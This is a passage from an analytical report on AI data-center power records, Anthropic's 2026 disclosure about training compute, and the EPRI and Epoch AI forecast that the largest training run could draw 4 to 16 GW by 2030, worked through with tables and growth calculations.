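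|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May–June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
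| July–October 2026 (projected) | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 |

New Carlisle is the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Colossus 2 is the successor to Colossus 1 and belongs to xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The last row contains projections. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1,037 MW on October 19, 2026, so it probably drew the most power of any AI data center in November if construction kept to schedule. That same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity. Colossus 2 can have more computing capacity with less power because its Nvidia chips are more efficient than the Amazon Trainium 2 chips at New Carlisle.

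The ten-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to all the records. Using only the first and last observed values gives a slightly slower rate, because power rose fourfold from August 2024 to June 2026, or doubled every 11 months. Including the projected 1,037 MW lengthens the doubling time to about 12 months. Either way, the largest site has grown at about the same rate as the largest training run did up to 2025.

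Epoch AI's list of future records continues with Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW in February 2027 and ends with Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin at 2,263 MW in May 2028. The record would then have grown only about 1.6x a year from 946 MW in June 2026. The list may leave out sites that companies have not yet announced, so it does not show that growth will slow.

### What the two rates imply about efficiency

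A site's computing capacity equals its power multiplied by its efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3x a year. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the implied gain in efficiency:

2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) = 3.28 ÷ 2.30 ≈ 1.43

That is 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for leading AI chips. H100 equivalents are always based on 8-bit speed, so none of the 43% comes from switching to a shorter number format.

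The match is less exact than it looks, because the site with the most power often isn't the one with the most computing capacity. In October 2025, New Carlisle had the most power, at 398 MW, but Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had more computing capacity with 321 MW. The choice of starting site affects the comparison even more. In August 2024, Google's Papillion site provided about 340 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 1 provided about 720 a month later. Colossus 2, at about 1,160, is an improvement of roughly 90% a year over Papillion but only 30% a year over Colossus 1. New Carlisle's 760 per megawatt in March 2026 was only slightly higher than Colossus 1's figure 18 months earlier.

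The amount of training a site can do with a given amount of power also depends on how efficient its chips are. A 900 MW site with Trainium 2 chips and a 600 MW site with Nvidia's GB200s can do about the same amount of training.

### Why one run and one site differ

A run may use only part of a site. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and Cursor, which makes software for programmers, all use Colossus 2. A run could draw all 946 MW only if two of them gave up their share while it lasted. A site's ownership also doesn't reliably show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI used for Grok 3, and part of Colossus 2.

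A developer's machines are also spread over many sites. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW in 2023. The largest site it used was Fairwater Atlanta, whose 321 MW it shared with Microsoft. Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, had 211 MW. Even if OpenAI had used all of Fairwater Atlanta, the site would have made up only 17% of its capacity. A run confined to one site could therefore have drawn at most about 320 MW of IT power, but a run spread over several sites could have drawn more.

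Anthropic's capacity was more concentrated. OpenAI estimated in a memo to its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats this figure with caution because it is one company's estimate of a rival, and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. New Carlisle's 626 MW would be 45% of the 1.4 GW. An Amazon site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had another 284 MW.

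The site records also count only IT power, while most estimates for runs include cooling. At a PUE of 1.2, Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,140 MW of facility power. Dividing a run's facility power by a site's IT power therefore overstates the run's share of the site.

### How developers divide their computing

Developers run inference and research on the chips that a training run leaves free. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60% and 40%, according to Epoch AI, which drew on press reports. Research took a larger share in the first half of 2026, when less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

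Most of the research share goes to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. Ostrovsky found that final runs took less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. No comparable figure is public for Anthropic. If Anthropic resembled the other three, final runs would have taken at most 15% of its total computing in 2025 (a quarter of the 60% research share).

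Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate their computing, among other measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for the week of July 13–20, 2026. Safety work used about 6% of research and development computing, and research carried out by AI systems used about 12%. These categories are based on the purpose of the work or who does it, and either could include both training runs and small experiments, so neither percentage helps to estimate the power of the largest run.

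A share of a year's computing does not determine peak power. A developer could use 15% of a year's computing by running 15% of its chips all year or all of its chips for 55 days. With 1.4 GW of capacity, the first option would draw 210 MW and the second 1.4 GW. Real schedules fall between these extremes, but nobody outside the companies knows where.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic released rare information about the size of its runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, responded to a chart from OpenAI with a similar one showing Anthropic's pretraining loss, or prediction error, over time. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the computing behind Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶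 FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covers both announcements.

The exact wording leaves a good deal open. McCandlish's claim concerns "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, and Anthropic adds that many used "considerably less". It therefore sets no limit for:

- the minority of released models that the word "most" leaves out
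- models that Anthropic has trained but not released
- models from any other developer

The figure appears to include reinforcement learning. McCandlish later clarified that it does, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. Reinforcement learning has become a substantial part of training, so a figure for pretraining alone could have been much lower than the total.

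How Anthropic counts a model built on an earlier one is less clear. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling and replied in the same discussion, infers from the loss charts that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting from scratch. If Anthropic counted only the added training, its figure would leave out the original run, as the power figure for Google's Minerva does. McCandlish's statement also does not specify whether the operations are 8-bit or 16-bit.

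Anthropic has not named the exceptions. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible because Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest released model. Before the announcement, Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster equivalent to 50,000 H100s, and afterward cut the estimated cluster size to about 25,000. At 1,500 W each, 25,000 H100s would draw 38 MW of IT power.

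Some models were perhaps not far below the limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that regulators who rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which McCandlish expects would cover more Claude models. If it does, the additional models were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

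A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 44 MW of IT power on H100s or 22 MW on B200s, as calculated earlier. On New Carlisle's Trainium 2 chips it would need about 38 MW, if those chips are also half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. That is about 4% of the site's capacity in March 2026. Models that used much less compute would have needed less power, unless Anthropic trained them in less time.

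Such runs would also have used only a small part of Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, a million H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations in a year. One run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 1% of that, and ten would take about 8%. Anthropic's capacity has grown much since then. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The growth in Anthropic's total computing did not require most released models to grow with it.

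### Three numbers for late 2026

The available evidence suggests three very different figures for the power of a large run.

| Basis | Power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The trend up to 2025, extended to November 2026 | about 350 MW | one run, including cooling |
| The largest single site | about 1,000 MW | all IT equipment at the site |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days | 22–44 MW | one run, IT equipment only |

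The 350 MW in the first row extends EPRI's line, which starts at 80 MW in January 2025 and grows 2.2x a year. Grok 3's training run drew an estimated 110 to 150 MW in February 2025. Growth of 2.1x to 2.2x a year from that range would give about 420 to 620 MW by December 2026, so 350 MW is a cautious projection of the trend.

The first and last rows are consistent because they describe different models. The historical trend covers only the top five or ten models by training compute, and a Claude model below 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a third as much compute as Grok 3 and less than a fifth as much as Grok 4. Several such models might not qualify for the trend's sample, even though some were among the most capable in the world when Anthropic released them. Until 2025, it was fairly safe to assume that the most capable models were also among the largest by training compute, but that assumption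 mostly fails for Anthropic's 2026 models.

The largest run of 2026 by any developer may still have drawn 350 MW or more. On GB200 chips, a 100-day run at that power would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 13 times Anthropic's figure. Developers had the capacity for such a run. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and 350 MW is about 6% of that.

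### Has the trend held since 2025?

Three explanations could reconcile the growth of data centers with the modest size of the disclosed runs, each with different consequences for power draw.

| Explanation | Compute of the largest run in 2026 | Duration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth has stopped | up to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 100 days | no more than Grok 4's 150–300 MW |
| The largest runs are secret | about 10²⁷ FLOP or more | about 100 days | 350 MW or more |
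| Runs are shorter and use more chips | 1–3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | one to three weeks | 350 MW or more |

Final training runs may have stopped growing because developers found better uses for additional chips. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms, not only to more computing. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the computing, a developer may use the rest for experiments to find the next improvement. If this explanation is right, final runs should take a shrinking share of total computing, and any chip counts published later should show no run much larger than Grok 4's. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one company. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. A less efficient developer would need a larger run to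 build an equally good model.

**The largest runs are secret.** Epoch AI acknowledges that public data on the training compute of closed frontier models have been scarce since early 2025. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and OpenAI's includes one from November. Anthropic's November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2 on a general measure of capabilities. But better data or algorithms can lower loss, as can a larger run, so the charts do not show how much power any of these models needed.

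If the trend held, later disclosures should include a run of around 10²⁷ FLOP. The exceptions that Nesov suspects at Anthropic would not be large enough. In one calculation, Nesov assumes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size, lasting 100 days on GB200s, would draw about 80 MW including cooling, less than a quarter of the trend value. A run that kept the trend going would have to be for another Anthropic model or, perhaps more likely, for another developer's model.

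**Runs are shorter and use more chips.** A small run can still draw a lot of power if it is short. At 350 MW, GB200s would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. In March 2026, New Carlisle could have done the same computation in about four days with all its chips working at 40% utilization. Developers have a reason to use more chips for less time, since a model that finishes training in a week can reach customers or guide the next experiment months sooner.

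Frontier runs became longer up to 2025, which is evidence against a recent shift to shorter runs. Very large clusters also lose more time to communication and failures, and using a whole site for a week would interrupt everything else on it. Anthropic's three internal models in four months could have come from short runs, but they could equally be successive stages of one long run. If runs have become shorter, the power trend could have continued even though compute stopped growing. Grid operators would then see high peaks that last days, with little energy used in total.

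Different explanations can also be true of different companies. For most of Anthropic's released models, the trend has either broken or continued only because runs became much shorter. There is too little evidence to confirm or reject 350 MW for the largest run in the world, because nothing comparable is public for the 2026 models of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

More disclosures like Anthropic's would only partly help. A figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for another 2026 model would show that compute had kept growing, but estimating the power draw would still require the number of chips or the length of the run.

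Anthropic's next large run may be the best test. The company has delayed pretraining until January 2027, and Nesov guesses in backslashN's discussion that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run of that size on GB200s would need about 400 MW including cooling, compared with about 500 MW on EPRI's line for spring 2027. Newer chips would lower the power needed, and a shorter schedule would raise it.

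## The argument that one run will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, or 27 to 107 times the 150 MW they estimate for Grok 3. They used the identity introduced earlier, in which growth in power equals growth in compute divided by the product of growth in efficiency and growth in duration. They chose a range of future values for each of the three inputs, then combined the ranges by random sampling.

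### The calculation

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | trend in frontier models since 2018, with its 90% interval |
| Energy efficiency | 1.33x to 1.52x | trend in chips, with and without a full gain from 8-bit training |
| Run duration | 1.10x to 1.20x | judgment that growth will slow from 1.26x–1.50x |

The middle values give a quick answer:

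4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

To get a range, EPRI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each time, the program draws growth rates for compute, efficiency and duration, and calculates the growth in power. One draw might be 4.0x, 1.45x and 1.12x, which gives power growth of about 2.5x a year and a run of about 7 GW in 2030. Across all the draws, the median growth in power was 2.6x a year, the 10th percentile was 2.2x and the 90th was 2.9x.

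Combining the most extreme inputs would give a wider range, from 2.0x to 3.3x a year. The simulated range is narrower because three independently sampled inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

It is possible to check the simulation without running it. EPRI assumes that each input is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Treating all three ranges as 90% intervals, the standard deviations of the natural logarithms are 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for duration. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which is 0.106. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so growth in power should range from 14% below the median to 14% above it, in ratio terms:

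2.57 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 2.25 and 2.57 × 1.14 ≈ 2.93

That is very close to the published 2.2x and 2.9x. In the same check, compute accounts for about 79% of the variance, efficiency for 15% and duration for 6%.

The last step applies the growth rates to a starting value of 80 MW in January 2025.

| Growth per year | Increase over five years | January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2030, starting from 100 MW |
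|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 52-fold | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW | 5.2 GW |
| 2.6x | 119-fold | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW | 11.9 GW |
| 2.9x | 205-fold | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW | 20.5 GW |

The 4 to 16 GW range therefore comes from the 80 MW start and refers to the beginning of 2030. Another year of growth at the same rates would raise it to 9 to 48 GW, so the estimate depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year.

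The range largely leaves out uncertainty about whether past growth will continue, so it does not mean there is an 80% probability that the largest run will draw between 4 and 16 GW. The 3.6x to 4.9x range for compute growth measures how precisely past data determine the past trend. EPRI calls extending that trend to 2030 a simplification that sets aside the uncertainty about whether it will continue. Each simulated future also keeps one growth rate for all five years, so none includes a slowdown in 2028. EPRI itself considers the higher growth rates less likely to be achievable.

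### Will training compute keep growing 4.2x a year?

Compute has the largest effect on the result, so modest changes in its growth change the forecast substantially. The next table varies compute growth from a starting point of 80 MW, with efficiency and duration held at their middle values.

| Growth in compute | Growth in power | Power in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 3.1x a year | 21 GW |
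| 4.2x | 2.6x | 9 GW |
| 3.6x | 2.2x | 4 GW |
| 3x | 1.8x | 1.7 GW |
| 2x | 1.2x | 0.2 GW |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, so the first row is also an extrapolation of a real trend. If compute grows less than about 1.6x a year, power stops growing, because better chips and longer runs cover the whole increase. Power in 2030 also depends on when growth slows. If compute grew 4.2x a year until January 2028 and 2x a year after that, the largest run would draw about 2 GW in January 2030.

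The best reason to expect continued growth is that the trend has already lasted through several major changes in AI. Training compute began rising rapidly with image-recognition models in the early 2010s and kept rising when language models took over around 2020. According to research that EPRI cites, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds every year over roughly the same decade, but developers still trained larger and larger models.

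They did so because larger runs reliably produced better models. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, a relationship researchers call a scaling law, and the pattern has held over many orders of magnitude. Scores on standard benchmarks also tend to rise with scale. A shortage of text could break the pattern, but EPRI cites an estimate that there is enough text for several more years of growth, and developers can also train on images, video and audio.

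Reinforcement learning is another reason to expect larger training runs. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, keep improving with more training, although some observers had expected developers to shift their computing from training models to running them. EPRI also argues that the more a model costs to run, the more a developer gains by training a better or cheaper one. In a simplified economic model from Epoch AI, the best policy is to spend about equally on training and on use.

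Growth in reinforcement learning could even raise power draw faster than compute, because chips do less useful work per second during that stage. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, since the model spends much of the time generating answers. If utilization is 25% in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, a run that splits its operations equally between the two needs about 75% more chips than a pretraining-only run with the same total compute and duration. EPRI's forecast leaves out changes in utilization.

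Developers also have more money than they did when the forecast came out. *An update on AI's most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. As of November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Since AI chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, these companies can buy roughly 4 to 5 times as much computing each year as the year before. Growth in each company's total computing has therefore matched or exceeded 4.2x a year.

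#### Cost

Sustaining that growth until 2030 would be extremely expensive. EPRI estimates that xAI's Memphis cluster cost $7 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training runs has grown 2.4x a year, and the cost of the largest clusters has grown about as fast. After five more years at that rate, one cluster would cost about $560 billion. At the 1.9x a year that Pilz and colleagues measured for supercomputer hardware, it would cost about $170 billion.

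Estimating the cost from power gives similar amounts. EPRI estimates that $371 billion of investment in 2025 could pay for about 10 GW of AI capacity, or $37 billion per gigawatt. It expects that price to stay roughly constant because chips' computing per dollar is improving almost as fast as their computing per watt. At that price, a 4 GW cluster would cost about $150 billion and a 16 GW cluster about $600 billion. The owner could use the cluster for other work after the run, so only part of the cost would be attributable to the run. Even so, $600 billion is 12 times what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

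Total spending also limits growth. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing capacity. They can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing capacity every year while the world total triples, they reach about 40% after 2.5 years and 80% after five. Once they can't take a larger share, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Quadrupling every year would then require the industry to more than double its investment annually, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

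In that illustration, the limit does not take effect until around the end of 2030, after the forecast's date. It would take effect earlier if Google, Meta and xAI grew as fast as the top two. A developer could delay the limit's effect on its largest run by giving that run a bigger share of its machines.

#### Better algorithms and competing uses

Progress in algorithms can reduce the need for larger runs. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, then after two years a developer could train a model that would previously have taken nine times as much compute, without increasing the compute it uses. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. EPRI argues that such gains can also encourage spending, because each operation becomes more valuable. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, every large US cloud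 company announced a substantial increase in AI investment.

That response is good evidence about investment but weaker evidence about the size of the largest run. Anthropic has kept increasing its spending while training most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can spend the savings from better algorithms on experiments instead of on a larger final run. Final runs already take a minority of their research computing, about 10% at OpenAI in 2024 according to Denain and Wu.

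This low share could move in either direction. A developer that raised its largest run from 10% to 40% of its computing could quadruple the run without buying more chips, which is about one year of growth at the 4.2x rate. But serving customers takes the same chips, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that turns away paying customers to free chips for training loses revenue now in exchange for a model that may earn more later.

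#### Decisions to slow down

In 2026 the leading developers also began to delay training on purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

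Pauses this short barely affect the forecast. At 2.6x a year, a six-week delay that developers never made up would lower the 2030 figure by about 10%. A one-year pause by every leading developer would cut the range from 4–16 GW to about 2–6 GW, unless they used the time to build larger clusters and then caught up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown, and argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. No developer or government has adopted such a plan, but if they did, the 2030 forecast would no longer apply.

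Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a more limited proposal. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a rule could shrink the largest pretraining runs, since better algorithms reach a given loss with less compute each year. It would not directly restrain reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

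#### The record so far

If training compute had grown 4.2x a year from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Grok 3 was above the trend when it came out, so half that amount would also fit the forecast. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Secrecy may explain the difference. But even the run that Nesov guesses Anthropic will begin in January 2027, at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would use less compute than the forecast implies for that date. If it finished in April and was then the largest in the world, compute would have grown only about 1.8x a year since Grok 3. At the forecast's rates for efficiency and duration, that would raise power by about 10% a year. The evidence for growth of 4x or more a year is therefore much better for a developer's total computing than for its largest run. Extending growth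 of 4.2x a year to 2030 is a reasonable scenario, but the disclosures of 2026 make it look more like a high estimate than a central one.

### How long can a run last?

EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow 10–20% a year, well below the past rate of 26–50%. Many recent frontier runs lasted about 100 days. Starting from that length, runs in 2030 would last 161 days at 10% annual growth, 249 days at 20%, and more than two years at 50%.

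The case against very long runs comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer that has a fixed budget, wants a model by a certain date and must decide when to buy chips and start. Starting early gives the run more time. Starting late gives it better chips. If computing per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, then a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T achieves:

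Compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length:

T − S = 1 ÷ g

If the run is shorter than 1 ÷ g, the extra computing time from starting a little earlier outweighs the loss from using worse chips. If the run is longer, the developer would do better to start later, because a competitor that does so and finishes on the same day will have the better model.

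The answer depends on what else improves while the developer waits.

| What improves during the wait | g per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 14.6 months |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, adding new chips during the run | no simple formula | 10.2 months |
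| Chips and algorithms, rates updated in 2025 | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The 14-to-15-month limit that EPRI uses comes from the second row. Rising budgets shorten the limit because a developer that waits can buy more chips. They do not affect it if the developer can spend the new money on extra chips during the run and algorithms do not improve. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the 10.2-month case, in which algorithms improve but the run keeps the training method it started with.

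They expected their limits on the length of a run to be too high. They took the rate of algorithmic progress from a 2020 study of image recognition, and they suspected that some kinds of progress were faster. Uncertainty about the future is another reason to avoid committing money to one long run, and long runs suffer more from hardware failures and bugs.

Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips' computing per dollar improves 1.35x a year, the limit on run length falls to 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4x a year, the trend for frontier language models, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

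The newer limit of 8.6 months supports the forecast better than the 2022 limit of 14.6 months. Training durations would have to grow 35% a year to go from 100 days to 14.6 months in five years, so the 2022 limit alone would have allowed the historical trend for notable models to continue. Reaching 8.6 months, or about 262 days, in the same period requires growth of only 21% a year, which is almost exactly the top of EPRI's range.

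Developers also have little reason to extend a run all the way to the limit. In the same formula, with the 2025 rates, a 100-day run achieves 71% of the best possible result, a 161-day run 90%, and a 200-day run 97%. The last two months before the limit add only the remaining 3%.

Competition favors even shorter runs. EPRI lists eight prominent models that various companies released between March 2024 and February 2025, about one every six weeks. During a nine-month run, a developer would see several rivals release models while its own methods became dated. It could release intermediate versions, but it would still be committed to much of the original design.

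Renting could shorten runs further. Sevilla and colleagues note that their limit does not apply to a developer that rents a small fraction of the available chips. Such a developer does best to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, according to Epoch AI, although under large multiyear contracts that make them more like owners. Within those contracts, however, a company has a similar option for a run that needs only a few percent of its chips. It can give the run many more chips for a shorter time at about the same total cost.

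Training runs thus seem likely to lengthen more slowly, which raises the power forecast because doing the same compute in less time takes a larger cluster. If compute grows 4.2x and efficiency 1.42x a year, a run in January 2030 would draw 5.7 GW if durations keep growing 26% a year, 9 GW if they grow 15% a year, and 18 GW if they stop growing. The expected slowdown is the main reason the simulation gives faster growth in power draw than the historical 2.2x a year.

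### Would developers build larger clusters to compensate?

The calculation so far assumes that developers will keep compute growing at the same rate when runs stop getting longer. They could instead keep expanding their clusters at the old pace and accept slower growth in compute. Slow growth in duration should then usually come with slow growth in compute, but the simulation draws the two independently.

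The historical rates given earlier imply that clusters have become about 3.0x faster each year. The table shows a large difference between a developer that keeps compute growing at 4.2x a year and one that keeps cluster speed growing at 3.0x a year, using the same efficiency trend for both.

| Growth in duration | Power in 2030 with compute fixed at 4.2x | Power in 2030 with cluster speed fixed at 3.0x | Growth in compute with cluster speed fixed |
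|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 3.3 GW | 3.3 GW | 4.2x |
| 15% a year | 9 GW | 3.3 GW | 3.5x |
| none | 18 GW | 3.3 GW | 3.0x |

If a developer fixes how fast its cluster grows, power draw depends only on that growth rate and on how fast chips become more efficient, not on how long the training run lasts. In that case, the limits on run length, however well established, don't support a forecast above the historical trend.

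EPRI considers continued 4x growth in compute debatable if training runs lengthen by only 10% a year, and less doubtful if they lengthen by 20%. Epoch AI writes that if runs stop getting longer, growth in compute could slow after 2027, or developers could respond by using more chips.

For this reason the authors also give a simpler forecast, which extends the measured growth in power of 2.2x a year. As Epoch AI explains, this method measures the trend in the clusters directly. It assumes that developers will keep enlarging their clusters as before, but not how they will divide future growth between training time and hardware. The forecast is 4.1 GW in January 2030.

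The simple forecast of 4 GW is closer to a central estimate than a floor for anyone who doubts that developers will build faster to make up for shorter runs, even though it matches the 10th percentile of the simulation. Lower figures are also consistent with past data. At the growth rate of 1.88x to 1.95x a year that EPRI calculated for AI supercomputers, 80 MW would grow to only about 2 GW.

Efficiency and compute are also linked. EPRI notes that a developer might use shorter number formats to do more training on the same cluster instead of saving power. Fast growth in efficiency would then tend to come with fast growth in compute, and the two would partly cancel in the calculation of power. If the inputs do move together, the simulation makes the spread caused by these three trends too wide, even though it omits the larger risk that the trends will not continue.

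Construction since the forecast has followed the simple trend more closely than the simulation. The IT power of the largest AI site has grown about 2.3x a year since mid-2024, compared with 2.6x in the simulation. A site's power is an imperfect guide to the power of a single run, but developers do not yet appear to be expanding faster to make up for a limit on how long runs can last, perhaps because few have reached it.

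### Other forecasts and how they stand

Several groups have projected power needs of the same order, but they do not all measure the same thing.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | trend in the power of top-ten runs | a 1 GW run in 2028 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | limits on power, chips, data and networks | a run of over 5 GW possible by 2030 |
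| Anthropic | March 2025 | company's own expectation | runs needing 5 GW by 2027 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 2025 | trend in AI supercomputers | a 9–10 GW machine in early 2030 |
| EPRI | August 2025 | compute, efficiency and duration | a 4–16 GW run in 2030 |

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated what would be feasible rather than extending a trend in power. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, an increase over 2024 models comparable to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power was likely to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI later put the power needed to sustain 4x annual growth at over 5 GW.

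Epoch AI's earlier judgment that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was feasible is a weaker claim than the 2025 forecast, because developers may not build everything that is possible. It also suggests that the upper part of the 4 to 16 GW range would be hard to reach. Starting from Grok 3, growth of 4.2x a year would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030, 2.5 times what Epoch AI judged feasible. Two years after that judgment, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is still feasible, but if Grok 4 is still the largest run, compute would have to grow 4.3x a year from now until the end of 2030 to reach it.

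Anthropic projected the fastest growth. EPRI reports that, in a March 2025 submission to the US government, the company predicted that by 2027 frontier runs would require networked clusters drawing 5 GW. EPRI notes that this is much faster than the historical trend and that the prediction came without a concrete plan for building such a cluster. Power would have to grow about 3.4x a year from Grok 3's 150 MW to reach 5 GW by the end of 2027.

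Anthropic's total capacity has nearly reached the 5 GW it predicted for a single run, going by outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. But a run that size would have to use almost all of the company's machines, at a time when most of its released models need a tiny fraction of them. Nesov's guess for the next large run implies around 400 MW. A 5 GW run in late 2027 is not impossible, but Anthropic's prediction currently looks at least a few years early.

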